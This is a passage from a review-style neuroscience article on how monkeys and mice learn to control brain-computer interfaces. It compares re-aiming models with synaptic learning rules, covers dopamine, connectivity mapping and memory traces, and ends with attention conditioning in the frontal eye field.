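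The model also made a new prediction about how fast the cursor can move in different directions. A neuron that fires 10 spikes a second can increase its rate by 30 but decrease it by only 10, so the patterns that the motor cortex can reach spread out in a cone. The cursor can move fastest in the direction that the decoder assigns to the centre of this cone. In the simulations, the correlation between a target's angle from this direction and the strongest available push was −0.66. Menéndez and colleagues then found a correlation of −0.41 in 46 sessions in which three monkeys had learned within-manifold decoders.

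That is a success for the model, though a correlation of −0.41 accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation. It is also limited as evidence for re-aiming. Firing rates can't fall below zero however the animal learns, so learning by changing synapses might produce a similar bias.

In the 2008 decoder-rotation data, the misread neurons shifted slightly further than the others, which looks like evidence that the brain had identified them. Menéndez and colleagues simulated a similar experiment in which the decoder misread half of the neurons by 75°. The misread neurons did not shift further than the correctly read ones when there were two command variables, but they did when there were more, up to the six tested.

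The model can reduce the error without identifying the misread neurons. Each extra variable drives some neurons more than others, and the optimisation selects combinations of variables that happen to change the misread group in a way that reduces the error. Chase and colleagues had raised this possibility with their example of imagined grip force, and the model shows that it can work in a whole network.

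The model matches the monkey data only roughly. Its simulated preferred directions shifted by 30° to 60°, compared with 20° to 40° in the two macaques that practised for several weeks. As the model used more command variables, the correctly read neurons moved back towards their original tuning, which the monkeys' neurons did not do. The model also does not reproduce the loss of modulation depth in the misread neurons.

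### Who does the searching?

The simulations find commands that would work, but by a method an animal could not use. With two command variables, the computer tried a dense set of directions around a circle. With more, it sampled 131,072 directions and refined the best one with a numerical optimiser. A monkey may get a few hundred attempts in a session. Menéndez and colleagues leave how the monkey finds the command to future work. They base their claim that the search is fast on the small number of variables, and did not simulate an animal learning at a realistic speed.

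They do suggest how an animal could narrow the search. The calibration task uses certain command variables, and if the monkey tries only those, it has far fewer possibilities to explore. This leads to a testable prediction that animals will learn more slowly after a calibration task that involves more variables.

If the brain stores the new command by changing synapses upstream of the motor cortex, it still has to solve the credit assignment problem there. Menéndez and colleagues suggest that an upstream network could instead hold the command in its ongoing activity and update it after each reward, without changing its synapses. That could work for an hour of practice, but it is harder to see how activity alone would preserve a skill from one day to the next.

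One of the two reviewers whose reports eLife published with the paper thought that a simpler network without internal connections could have made the main points. This reviewer also noted that re-aiming runs into difficulties in versions of the model where the internal connections restrict activity most tightly, and that comparing the sizes of the tuning shifts takes the model too literally. Menéndez and colleagues agreed that the model is best used for qualitative comparisons.

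The other reviewer had a more serious objection, that the paper never compares re-aiming directly with models in which synapses change. Such models can reproduce many of the same results, so the case for re-aiming depends largely on the argument that a search over few variables is more plausible. The reviewer also suggested that synaptic changes might better explain slow learning outside the manifold. Menéndez and colleagues replied that a larger search would also be slow, which is true, but then slowness can't help us choose between the two explanations.

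### Noise, reward and a change in a synapse

In 2010, Legenstein, Chase and colleagues proposed a rule by which synapses could solve the credit assignment problem without any information about the decoder. It builds on Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Their rule adds a reward signal and makes use of the random variation in a neuron's firing:

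change in weight = learning rate × input × (neuron's activity − its recent average) × (reward − recent average reward)

Suppose a synapse has a weight of 1. Its input fires at 10 spikes a second, and the learning rate is 0.001. The neuron has recently averaged 20 spikes a second, but by chance it now fires at 24. The average reward has been 0.5, and this time the animal gets a reward of 1. The change is:

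0.001 × 10 × (24 − 20) × (1 − 0.5) = +0.02

The weight rises to 1.02, so the same input will excite the neuron slightly more next time. If the extra spikes had come with no reward, the last term would have been −0.5 and the weight would have fallen to 0.98. If the input had been silent, the weight would have stayed the same.

The same reward signal can reach every neuron in the area. Take a conditioned neuron and a neighbour that the decoder ignores, both with the same input. Each fires 4 spikes a second above or below its average at random, and the reward depends only on the conditioned neuron:

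| Conditioned neuron | Neighbour | Reward relative to average | Change at conditioned neuron | Change at neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +4 | +4 | +0.5 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| +4 | −4 | +0.5 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| −4 | +4 | −0.5 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| −4 | −4 | −0.5 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Total | | | +0.08 | 0 |

On any single trial, the neighbour's synapse changes as much as the conditioned neuron's. Over many trials, the conditioned neuron's changes add up, while the neighbour's cancel out because its fluctuations are unrelated to the reward.

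The rule works more slowly when more neurons control the cursor. With one conditioned neuron, the reward closely follows that neuron's fluctuations. If a hundred neurons contributed equally and independently to the cursor's movement, each would account for about 1 percent of the variation in the reward, and its useful changes would take far more trials to distinguish. Neighbouring neurons also tend to vary together. In the table, a neighbour that always rose and fell with the conditioned neuron would also gain +0.08.

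Legenstein and colleagues applied their rule to a simplified model of the 2008 decoder-rotation experiment, and the misread neurons changed more than the others, much as they did in the monkeys. So a model that adjusts individual synapses and one that adjusts only a few commands can both produce this result.

### Dopamine and the striatum

Such a rule needs a widespread signal that reflects whether the reward was better or worse than usual. Dopamine is the usual candidate, because many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more after an unexpectedly good outcome and less after a disappointing one. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used light to stimulate these neurons in mice whenever the motor cortex produced a chosen pattern of activity, and the mice began to produce that pattern more often. Stimulating dopamine neurons can therefore reinforce a pattern of cortical activity, but this experiment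 doesn't establish that learning from water or food requires them.

Much of the brain's dopamine goes to the striatum, the main input stage of the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia are a group of deep structures involved in learning and selecting actions. Koralek and colleagues (2012) trained rodents to control the pitch of a tone with neurons in the motor cortex. As the animals learned, activity in the motor cortex and the striatum became more closely related. Many synapses need NMDA receptors to change, and mice that lacked these receptors in the striatum had trouble learning the task.

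Neely and colleagues (2018) rewarded animals for patterns of activity in the visual cortex instead. Inhibiting the part of the striatum that receives input from this area prevented learning, but inhibiting a neighbouring part did not. Once the animals had learned the task, they could still produce the rewarded patterns when the first part was inhibited.

Menéndez takes the Koralek and Neely experiments as evidence that the basal ganglia have a direct causal role in BCI learning. This fits well with a search over commands, because the basal ganglia could help select the cortex's inputs. But it doesn't rule out changes in the cortex. Neely and colleagues' last result suggests that, after learning, the animals could rely on another part of the brain, possibly the cortex itself.

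### Can activity reveal the learning rule?

Even if synapses in the motor cortex change, they might not follow a rule based on noise and reward. The brain could instead estimate how each neuron affects the cursor and use that estimate to send different corrections to different neurons. In *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) worked out how an experimenter could tell these possibilities apart.

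The method relies on the experimenter's ability to change the decoder suddenly. Suppose that only neuron A now moves the cursor right, so the true weights for A and B are 1 and 0, but the brain still uses its estimate from the old decoder, 0.8 and 0.6. If the cursor stops short of a target on the right, corrections based on this estimate will raise both neurons' activity, with B rising three quarters as much as A. This will move the cursor farther right because A has risen, but the change in B will have no effect. A rule based on independent noise and reward would raise only A on average, although individual updates would be erratic.

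Experimenters can't see most of the synapses involved, so Portes and colleagues look for the same bias in the neurons' activity. They fit an equation that predicts each moment's activity from the moment before, separately to data from early and late in learning. The difference between the two equations shows how learning changed the way activity develops, and they compare it with the changes that each learning rule predicts.

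The method correctly identified the learning rule in simulated networks that moved a cursor. Those networks handled delayed rewards with an eligibility trace, a fading record at each synapse of recent input and noise. A later reward could turn this record into a change in the synapse's weight.

A test on real neurons would be harder to interpret. Portes and colleagues assume that learning changes only the connections within the recorded network, so their main test can't show whether the animal was re-aiming. The test also requires an estimate of the brain's internal model of the decoder. If the neurons' noise is correlated, a reward-based rule will also change activity in a direction that differs from the decoder's, so the experimenter has to measure those correlations and allow for them.

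Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT has looked more directly for neuron-specific corrections in dendrites, the branches where neurons receive most of their input. In work that Francioni and colleagues first reported in 2023, mice controlled the orientation of a striped pattern with two small groups of neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards the rewarded orientation, while activity in the other turned it away. The researchers compared calcium signals in each neuron's distant dendrites with those in its cell body. The difference carried information about reward and error, and its sign depended on the neuron's group.

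A single reward signal sent equally to all neurons would not produce dendritic signals of opposite sign in the two groups. The dendritic signals also predicted how the neurons' activity would change with learning, as a teaching signal would. But this doesn't establish that they caused the change. If the mouse had found a command that excited one group and inhibited the other, some of the difference in the dendrites might reflect that command.

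### Looking for changed connections

In the preprint *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether connections in the motor cortex change. They trained 10 mice in 78 sessions. A single conditioned neuron controlled a motorised water spout, which started out of reach and had to travel 6 millimetres within 10 seconds. A pole attached to the spout touched the mouse's whiskers, so the mouse could feel the spout approaching.

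The researchers used calcium imaging to record a median of 481 neurons at once, and chose a new neuron to condition in each session. The neuron had to be fairly active, since a silent one would never move the spout, and it had to not already respond strongly to the sound that began each trial.

The mice learned quickly. By trial 40, after about seven minutes, the conditioned neuron's average response had risen 2.2-fold, from 0.22 to 0.49 on a standardised scale. Most of the other neurons changed little. In the median session, the conditioned neuron's response in the last second before the reward increased more than that of 86 percent of the recorded neurons. Its increase was still unusually large when the researchers compared it only with neurons that would have met their selection criteria, so the way they chose it doesn't explain the result.

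Individual sessions varied widely, though. In a quarter of them, the conditioned neuron's increase ranked in roughly the bottom 15 percent of the recorded neurons. Neurons close to it also tended to change more than distant ones. "Sparse" fairly describes the typical result, but the mice did not reliably single out one cell.

A sparse change in activity doesn't show where learning took place. Daie and colleagues trained two types of simulated network to raise one neuron's activity. In one, only the connections within the motor cortex could change, and in the other, only the connections from upstream could. Both learned within tens of trials and changed the conditioned neuron's activity more than that of most other neurons.

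The simulations suggested a way to tell whether connections within the motor cortex have changed or only the upstream inputs have. If two neurons fire together more because connections within the motor cortex have changed, stimulating one should now affect the other more. If only the upstream inputs have changed, the neurons may still fire together more, but that increase should not predict a change in the effect of stimulation.

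To measure these effects in mice, the researchers used neurons that glowed when active and responded to laser light. At the end of a session, they stimulated 100 different groups of ten neurons, one group at a time, about 20 times each. Each stimulation lasted a tenth of a second, and they measured the response of other neurons 30 to 100 micrometres away. The result, which they call "causal connectivity", shows that activity in one set of neurons affects another neuron, but the effect may pass through other cells.

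### What the weak correlations can bear

The main results are two correlations:

| What the researchers compared | Data | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How closely neurons fired together in the task, and the effect of stimulation afterwards | 18 sessions, 6 mice | 0.09 |
| The change in each of these from one day to the next | 12 pairs of sessions, 6 mice | 0.06 |

Both correlations are positive, as the model with changes inside the motor cortex predicts, and by the researchers' test both are very unlikely to be due to chance. But they are small. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in how connectivity changed.

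Some of this weakness must come from measurement. Each estimate of connectivity comes from about 20 noisy responses, and subtracting one day's estimate from another's adds the noise of both. The true relation could therefore be much stronger than 0.06. But a very small effect can be statistically significant in a large dataset, and this one had about 82,000 combinations of stimulated and responding neurons. They came from only six mice, and many included the same neurons, so there were fewer than 82,000 independent observations.

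The correlation is reasonable evidence that some connections within the motor cortex changed along with activity, but it doesn't show how much of the learning those changes explain. In simulated networks where both local and upstream connections could change, the correlation was of intermediate strength, so a weak correlation might also appear if most of the learning took place upstream. Daie and colleagues accept that upstream areas may have contributed.

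The timing of the maps is a further limitation. The mice improved within minutes, but the researchers made the two maps at the end of consecutive days, so a night's rest and the whole of the later session fell between them. Connections may have changed during the first 40 trials and produced the improvement, or they may have changed afterwards and helped preserve what the mouse had already learned by other means. Maps from just before and just after a session would narrow this down. Blocking synaptic changes in the motor cortex during the session would better test whether learning depends on them.

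### Neurons that fire before the trial

The clearest changes Daie and colleagues found involved neurons active one to two seconds before the trial began. These neurons gained influence over cells that were becoming active in the same period, and those cells gained influence over the rest of the recorded population. The researchers had expected neurons already active late in the trial to develop stronger connections to the conditioned neuron and to others that became more active at that time, but they didn't find this.

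In ordinary movement, the motor cortex has similar preparatory activity, which helps determine the activity that follows. When the mice had more of this activity before a trial, the trial was shorter, and the activity grew over the session as the mice improved. That fits the idea that preparation helped them, but some other change during the session, such as growing familiarity with the new neuron, could have caused both the increase in activity and the improvement.

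The researchers tested whether the altered connections could produce learning by building a small simulated network and strengthening its connections by hand to match the main changes in the mice. The conditioned neuron's activity then rose enough to move the spout. But the stronger connections raised activity late in the trial across the whole simulated population, so the network explains how the conditioned neuron could become more active, but not why its activity usually rose more than its neighbours' did.

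The network also does not explain how the brain selects which connections to strengthen, because the researchers made that choice themselves. They suggest that the brain may assign credit to preparatory neurons because these neurons have a large effect on later activity. They also suggest that these neurons may instead be more open to change, for example because they receive more of the chemical signals that promote it.

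### Where the two answers conflict

The two groups disagree mainly about the first minutes or hours of practice. Menéndez and colleagues think the motor cortex's connections matter little at this stage, while Daie and colleagues argue that changes in these connections can support learning within a few trials. Menéndez and colleagues still expect real learning to combine re-aiming with changes in the motor cortex's synapses, but they think the synapses probably change more slowly.

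The argument that changing synapses would take too long is strongest for decoders that use dozens of neurons. A single conditioned neuron is the easiest case for a rule based on noise and reward, because the reward depends closely on that neuron's own fluctuations. The large number of synapses also matters less if only a small part of the network changes. Daie and colleagues make this point about the preparatory neurons, and Menéndez and colleagues argue similarly for searching over a few commands.

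The mouse experiment doesn't rule out re-aiming either. A mouse could have found an existing command that happened to excite the conditioned neuron and few of the others nearby. Stronger connections among the preparatory neurons might then have made that command more effective. In that case, the brain would not have needed to work out which single neuron had earned the water.

Differences between the experiments make it hard to conclude more. The monkeys moved a cursor in several directions with dozens of units, and the researchers inferred what had changed from activity alone. The mice had to raise the activity of a single neuron in the upper layers of the cortex, with a different neuron chosen each day. Nobody has yet mapped connections in a monkey while it learned the decoders that the re-aiming model describes.

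Menéndez and colleagues propose a test like the one Hwang and colleagues described, using a decoder that requires a pattern outside those the animal's natural behaviour produces. In their model, the fixed connections limit the patterns that commands can produce to about 12 dimensions, even when the search covers every available command. The animal could therefore never master such a decoder by re-aiming alone, however long it practised, but it could through changes in its synapses.

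## Does the neuron keep its old job once the reward stops?

If synapses in the motor cortex change while a monkey learns to use a BCI, the changes could remain when the monkey goes back to using its arm. The best evidence suggests that a neuron's tuning for reaching mostly survives alongside a separate tuning for the BCI. However, learning can leave changes that don't affect performance. Much less is known about whether the neuron's spikes still have the same effect on muscles.

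Take again a neuron that prefers 90° in reaching and, after training, 0° in the BCI task. The experimenter then tests reaching again, and later brings back the BCI:

| Outcome | Preferred direction in reaching | When the BCI returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal | 90° | The monkey has to learn the decoder again |
| Coexistence | 90° | The neuron fires most for 0° straight away |
| Lasting change | No longer 90° | Either is possible |

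A washout alone can't show whether neurons have lost their learned tuning or can still return to it. When the misread neurons in the decoder-rotation study lost their extra shift, for example, the monkeys might have forgotten what they had learned or merely stopped using it.

### How much does tuning change anyway?

To show that conditioning caused a lasting change, an experimenter needs to know how much the neuron's tuning would have changed over the same days without it. Neuroscientists use the term "representational drift" for gradual changes in neural activity that have no clear connection to what the animal is learning.

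Researchers disagree about how much neurons' tuning drifts in the motor cortex. Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, describe conflicting results. In some experiments neurons kept the same relation to a well-practised movement, and in others the relation changed. Tuning could appear to change because a monkey sits differently or uses its muscles slightly differently, or because of ordinary learning.

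Measurement error adds to the problem. If each estimate of a preferred direction has a standard error of 10°, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14°. Even if no neuron changes, the apparent shifts will have an average size of about 11°.

Drift can also obscure a real training effect. Suppose neurons seem to shift by an average of 16° in the two weeks before training and 18° in the two weeks during it. If drift and training push each neuron in unrelated directions, the squares of their effects add, so the training effect is √(18² − 16²), or about 8°, rather than the 2° given by simple subtraction.

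Indirect neurons are an imperfect baseline because conditioning can change them too, so comparing them with direct neurons reveals only the change specific to the rewarded cells. Measuring the same neurons repeatedly before training gives a better baseline, as the experimenters did in the mouse visual cortex study. If tuning hardly changes during training, a separate baseline matters less, because drift and training can't have had much effect unless they happened to cancel out.

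### The same neurons for up to 19 days

Most earlier BCI experiments used different neurons and a new decoder every day, so they couldn't show whether a learned pattern lasts. Ganguly and Carmena kept the same neurons and decoder across days. They recorded 75 to 100 well-isolated units a day in the motor cortex of two macaques, P and R, and chose a small group that looked the same from day to day. Monkey P used 15 of these units for up to 19 days, and monkey R used 10.

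The monkeys first reached for eight targets with one arm in a robotic exoskeleton, which measured the shoulder and elbow angles. The experimenters used data from this session to fit a linear decoder that estimated both angles from the neurons' firing. They then took the arm out of the exoskeleton, restrained it and let the decoder move the cursor. The decoder stayed fixed after the first day.

Both monkeys improved steadily. P reached a stable level after day 8, and from then on he could control the cursor accurately within the first few minutes of a session. His neurons' tuning in the BCI task settled at about the same time. Between days 9 and 19, 14 of his 15 units showed no significant change in preferred direction. Seven of them, and five of R's ten, had a lasting increase in modulation depth compared with early practice.

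The monkeys were using most of these neurons. When the experimenters removed three randomly chosen neurons from the decoder, accuracy fell by more than half, and successful movements took about twice as long.

Ganguly and Carmena also measured the neurons' tuning for reaching in daily sessions with the exoskeleton. That tuning stayed stable across days, while the same neurons' tuning in the BCI task changed and then settled. The monkeys spent about two hours a day on the BCI and used their arms naturally for most of the rest of the day.

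This is good evidence of coexistence, but the choice of neurons may have favoured that result. Ganguly and Carmena picked units whose properties stayed the same over several days. They relied mainly on spike shape and the intervals between spikes, but also treated stable arm tuning as a sign that they were still recording the same cells. If BCI practice had changed a neuron's arm tuning, they might have mistaken it for a different neuron and left it out. The 15 units were also a small and unusually stable part of the population.

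The experimenters measured arm tuning between BCI sessions, while training continued, so their results show what happens when the reward stops for the day but not months after training ends. Daily reaching may help preserve arm tuning, and a paralysed person who uses a BCI for years gets no such practice.

### Did the neurons' BCI tuning really change?

In a commentary on the experiment, Lebedev (2017) accepts that the monkeys learned to use a fixed decoder but questions what can be inferred about their neurons from the tuning measurements.

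In a BCI task, a neuron's preferred direction depends on both the decoder and which other neurons fire at the same time. Suppose neuron 1 pushes the cursor right and neuron 2 pushes it up. If they fire independently, their preferred directions will be 0° and 90°. If their firing rates always rise and fall together by the same amount, the cursor moves diagonally, and both will seem to prefer 45°. So learning could change a neuron's measured preferred direction by changing its correlation with other neurons.

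Lebedev also objects to the time windows. The decoder combined one second of firing, in ten 100-millisecond bins, but Ganguly and Carmena measured tuning over either 200 milliseconds or two seconds. The cursor's path also changed, from winding to nearly straight. Ganguly and Carmena had tried to allow for this by comparing firing with the cursor's actual direction every 100 milliseconds, and they still found that tuning changed during learning.

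The monkeys might also have pushed against the arm restraint in different directions. Based on video and muscle recordings in some sessions, Ganguly and Carmena say that neither monkey moved its arm, but Lebedev points out that they didn't publish the muscle data. If the monkeys were pushing, the neurons may have been doing something close to their old job during the BCI task.

These objections make it harder to say what the monkeys learned. They matter less for whether arm tuning survived, because in the reaching sessions the monkeys moved the cursor with their arms, without the decoder.

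### Two decoders, one set of neurons

Ganguly and Carmena also tested whether the neurons could keep one BCI tuning while the monkey learned another. After P had practised with his first decoder for 19 days, they fitted a second one to a new reaching session. It used the same 15 neurons, but the elbow weights were significantly different for four of them and the shoulder weights for seven. P then practised with both decoders every day, and the targets' colour showed him which one was in use.

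He performed worse with the new decoder at first, but his old skill came back quickly whenever the experimenters restored the old one. By the fourth day he succeeded in more than 97 percent of trials with each decoder.

Nine of the 15 units had significantly different tuning under the two decoders. Tuning under the old decoder still closely matched its earlier form, with an average correlation of 0.86, while tuning under the new decoder had a correlation of only 0.3 with the earlier patterns. P could therefore switch between two sets of tuning within a session, and the neurons had a third when he used his arm.

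This looks much more like coexistence than reversal, because P didn't have to relearn the old decoder. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces*, a 2013 review, treats the fixed-decoder results as evidence that the brain stores BCI control as a skill, much as it stores a natural movement. However, only one monkey did the two-decoder test, and both decoders came from the same kind of arm movement. P might have re-aimed by imagining a slightly different movement for each colour.

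### The neurons the decoder ignored

Ganguly, Wallis and Carmena (2011), in *Reversible large-scale modification of cortical networks during neuroprosthetic control*, also studied indirect neurons. Macaques again controlled a cursor with a chosen group of motor cortex neurons (direct) while the experimenters recorded others nearby (indirect). Both groups had different preferred directions during cursor control than during arm movement.

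As the monkeys learned, the modulation of indirect neurons fell relative to that of direct neurons. According to a reader's notes on the paper from 2015, this difference was absent at first and appeared once the monkeys had become skilled. The preferred directions didn't all rotate the same way, which they would have done if the monkeys had simply aimed at a fixed angle to the target. The activity of the indirect neurons was still related to the cursor task in a fairly consistent way from day to day.

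The experimenters compared reaching before and after BCI control to test whether these changes carried over to the arm. Modulation depth changed during the BCI task but was similar in the two reaching sessions, which is why Ganguly and colleagues call the changes "reversible" in their title. They conclude that the BCI changes coexisted with the long-established network for arm control.

Their results support coexistence better than reversal, since the BCI changes were also stable from one day to the next. If the changes had disappeared whenever the monkey used its arm, it would have had to relearn them each time. But a similar modulation depth doesn't show that a neuron's tuning is unchanged, because the neuron could respond just as strongly as before and prefer a different direction. The direct measurements of arm tuning in the 2009 experiment therefore remain important.

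Lebedev thinks the 2011 experiment controlled better for hidden movements, but he suggests that the monkeys may have driven the cursor with activity that normally prepares an instructed reach. That would be another form of re-aiming, and the neurons' normal responses when the arm moved again would then be less surprising.

### A trace in the familiar task

A monkey can return to its old level of performance even if its neurons don't return to their old activity. Losey, Hennig and colleagues tested this in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex* (2024), with data from 43 sessions in three monkeys. Their group had partly analysed most of these sessions before.

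In each session, the monkey used a familiar decoder, learned a new one over several hundred trials, and then went back to the familiar one. The new decoders required neural activity patterns inside the intrinsic manifold, so the monkeys could learn them in a day. About 90 units controlled the cursor, and the arm stayed still throughout.

The researchers calculated how the activity recorded with the familiar decoder would have moved the cursor through the new one. They measured progress, the cursor's speed towards the target in millimetres per second. The memory trace is the increase in this hypothetical progress between the first and third stages.

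A small example with invented firing rates shows how this works. Suppose the familiar decoder adds neurons A and B, the new decoder uses only A, and both ignore C:

| Activity with the familiar decoder | A | B | C | Familiar decoder: A + B | New decoder: A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning the new decoder | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Afterwards, if activity reverts | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
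| Afterwards, if it drifts in C | 10 | 10 | 9 | 20 | 10 |
| Afterwards, with a memory trace | 14 | 6 | 5 | 20 | 14 |

In the last row, the cursor moves exactly as well as before, but the activity would now work better with the new decoder. The memory trace is 14 − 10, or 4. Drift could also change A and B, but it should worsen the new decoder's output as often as it improves it.

The monkeys' activity did not revert in the third stage. It was clearly different for many targets, and individual neurons' tuning had changed. On average, the activity also worked better with the new decoder, even though that decoder no longer affected the cursor or the reward. The trace was positive for 218 of the 344 session-target combinations (63 percent).

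### How strong is the evidence for the trace?

There was a trace in 63 percent of cases, which is a consistent tendency with many exceptions. Monkeys J and N had a positive trace on average, but the average trace in monkey L, who generally learned less, did not differ clearly from zero. Within each monkey, the trace tended to be larger for targets where the monkey had learned more, though learning accounted for only 13 to 29 percent of the variation.

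Losey and colleagues also considered whether unstable recordings could explain the result. If an electrode moved slightly and changed the measured activity in the same way for every target, this might help rightward cursor movement with the new decoder but would hurt leftward movement. The average across all eight targets was positive, so this explanation is unlikely.

The choice of decoders could have inflated the trace somewhat. The researchers picked new decoders that the monkey's familiar activity would control poorly. If some of that poor control came from a temporary feature of the activity at the start of the day, the activity could later have suited the new decoder better without any learning. But the trace was linked to the amount learned, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

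The trace was also still there at the end of the 22 or so sessions with the longest third stages. This covers only an hour or so after learning, so it doesn't show whether the trace would have lasted overnight.

### Why performance survived

In the example, the rise in A and the fall in B are together output-null for the familiar decoder, meaning that they don't move the cursor through it. Losey and colleagues divided the real memory trace into an output-null part and a part that did move the cursor through the familiar decoder. For the targets with a positive trace, the output-null part was reliably positive, while the average contribution of the other part was not clearly different from zero, so almost all of the consistent trace was output-null.

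This was partly inevitable, because once a monkey is again moving the cursor as well as before, any remaining change in its activity can't have much effect on the familiar decoder's output. It is more informative that these changes tended to suit the decoder the monkey had just learned, since they could have gone in many other directions.

The monkeys did not seem to be compromising between the two decoders. Performance was usually a little worse in the third stage than in the first, perhaps because the monkeys were tired or no longer thirsty. But they were faster than in the first stage for 48 targets, and the trace was larger for those targets than for the other 296. If the trace had come at the expense of control, it should have been largest where performance was worst.

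When the familiar decoder returned, the monkeys usually found a new way of performing the old task instead of simply undoing their learning. Losey and colleagues compared the direction in which activity changed during learning with the direction in which it changed after the decoder returned. The angle between them would have been 180° if the second change had reversed the first, but it was usually well below that.

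This change lasted at least for the rest of the session. But the neurons' old job in this experiment was to move a cursor with a familiar decoder, and the researchers did not test whether tuning for arm movements had changed.

### Does a trace mean the skill is stored there?

In a recent modelling study of what produces these traces, researchers trained networks of 400 simulated neurons on a familiar decoder, then a new one, then the familiar one again. Training adjusted connections to reduce the cursor's errors. It included no special mechanism to protect old skills, but memory traces still appeared. The traces disappeared when the researchers reset the connections that had changed while the network learned the new decoder.

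So the brain may not need a dedicated mechanism to form such traces. A network can perform the familiar task with many different patterns of activity, and if it has just learned something else, it may settle on one close to its current pattern.

The modellers also brought back the new decoder, which Losey and colleagues had not done, to test how much skill remained. Networks with larger traces usually did better when they used it again. But when the modellers added a strong signal indicating which decoder was in use, the traces shrank even though the networks retained almost all their skill with the new decoder. The signal had separated the activity for the two tasks, so learning from one no longer showed in the activity during the other.

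The rest of the network may therefore have changed even if a neuron's tuning in the old task has not. A change in tuning also doesn't show where the learning took place, because traces appeared in the simulated motor cortex even when the modellers allowed learning only in a separate upstream network. However, these results come from artificial networks trained by gradient descent, and the modellers chose the strength of the signal.

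### Coexistence or lasting change?

Ganguly and Carmena found stable tuning when monkeys returned to using their arms, while Losey and colleagues found changed activity when monkeys returned to a familiar decoder. The modelling study suggests that both could be right because the first experiment gave the monkey a stronger cue that the task had changed. The monkey's arm was free to move in one task and restrained in the other. In the second experiment, the arm stayed still, and the monkey moved a cursor to the same eight targets throughout.

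That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying the cue in the same way for monkeys. The experiments also differed in what they measured. Losey and colleagues looked for a specific change across about 90 units within a session, while Ganguly and Carmena compared the tuning of 10 to 15 selected units across days. A small trace in arm movement could have gone unnoticed.

Losey and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which BCI learning helped monkeys learn a related arm task, although their neural activity during reaching afterwards returned to what it had been. They also cite work from 2022 in which monkeys learned to reach while a force pushed their arm sideways. A shift in the activity that prepares each reach remained after the experimenters removed the force. Ordinary motor learning can therefore also leave lasting changes in neural activity, which is another reason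 to compare conditioned neurons with a baseline.

The evidence on arm tuning best supports coexistence, though a small lasting change is still possible. There is little evidence of reversal in the strict sense, because P recovered his skill with the old decoder too quickly to have lost it. Using a dual-control task, researchers later showed that BCI control can also be separated from ongoing wrist movement, even when both depend on the same cortical region.

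### The neuron's effect on muscles

All of these experiments measured when neurons fire, not whether their spikes still affect the arm. Fetz and Finocchio separated a cell's activity from that of the biceps, but this can't settle the question either.

Some motor cortex neurons connect directly to the spinal motor neurons that drive hand and finger muscles. Researchers can estimate a neuron's effect on a muscle with a *spike-triggered average*. They record the muscle's electrical activity, cut out a short section around each of the neuron's spikes and average thousands of these sections. Unrelated muscle activity mostly cancels out, but if the spikes help excite the muscle, a small peak remains a few milliseconds after the spike.

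In 2007, Davidson and colleagues in Marc Schieber's laboratory at the University of Rochester reported in *Science* that a motor cortex neuron's effect on muscles can change quickly. Their task used rewards to give monkeys an incentive to strengthen the functional link between a neuron and muscles. An effect that was absent in some periods often appeared in others. The laboratory similarly describes neurons that had highly significant effects on certain muscles during some behaviours and none during others.

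One reason is that the same spike makes a difference only when other inputs have already brought the motor neuron close to its threshold. Davidson and colleagues found that greater muscle activity, faster firing and synchrony between neurons could not always explain the changes. So other influences on the route from cortex to muscle must matter too.

A neuron's effect on a muscle is not fixed, so if its spikes stop affecting the biceps during a BCI task, the muscle may just be too quiet for the effect to appear. To test whether conditioning changed the neuron's output, researchers would have to compare spike-triggered averages from the same natural movement before and after training, with similar muscle activity each time. They would also need to know how much the average varies over the same number of days without training. Ganguly and Carmena did not make this comparison, and Losey and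 colleagues could not, because their monkeys' arms stayed still.

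## What happens when the rewarded neuron serves vision, attention or memory?

A monkey can activate many of the neurons in its motor cortex at any time by moving its arm. But neurons in visual and memory areas normally respond to something in the world, such as a striped pattern or the corner of a room. If an animal learns to fire one of these neurons at will, the neuron may be active when the thing it usually responds to isn't there.

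The animal could produce the rewarded firing by performing the mental act that the neuron normally serves, such as attending to part of a screen or thinking of a place. This would be re-aiming with a thought instead of a movement. The animal could also produce the firing without the act. To tell which it is doing, an experimenter needs a test of the act that doesn't rely on the rewarded neuron's firing rate. For example, if a monkey earns juice by attending to one spot, it should also get better at noticing things there.

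### Attention in the frontal eye field

The frontal eye field, part of the prefrontal cortex, helps direct the eyes and visual attention. Many of its neurons fire in response to objects in one part of the visual field, called the receptive field, or just before a saccade (a rapid eye movement) towards it. In *Selective Attention from Voluntary Control of Neurons in Prefrontal Cortex*, Schafer and Moore (2011) rewarded rhesus monkeys for changing the firing rate of these neurons.

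The monkeys heard a sound that tracked the neurons' firing over the previous half second. In "up" trials they earned a reward whenever the rate rose above a threshold, and in "down" trials whenever it fell below one. They had to keep their gaze on a spot in the middle of a blank screen, so they couldn't succeed by looking around. At most recording sites, they produced significantly different rates in the two kinds of trial. The amount of control was unrelated to whether a neuron responded mainly to visual objects or mainly before saccades.

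To find out whether attention had changed too, Schafer and Moore interrupted some trials at random with a visual search, in which the sound stopped and a set of shapes appeared. The monkey earned a reward for making a saccade to a tilted bar, or for keeping its eyes still if there was no bar. The monkeys missed the bar more often in down trials than in up trials, but only when it was in the receptive field. If they had been raising the neurons' firing by becoming more alert, they should have searched better everywhere on the screen in up trials. The neurons also distinguished the bar from the other shapes better in up trials. Conditioning did not affect the frequency or form of the monkeys' saccades, which is evidence that they had not been preparing an eye movement.

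Schafer told The Scientist that the monkeys did this "without eye movements, visual stimulation, or training of any behavioral response." The monkeys also earned rewards for the search, but their rewards for changing the firing rate never depended on how well they searched. The improvement at the receptive field is therefore good evidence that the neurons' usual function accompanied the rewarded firing.

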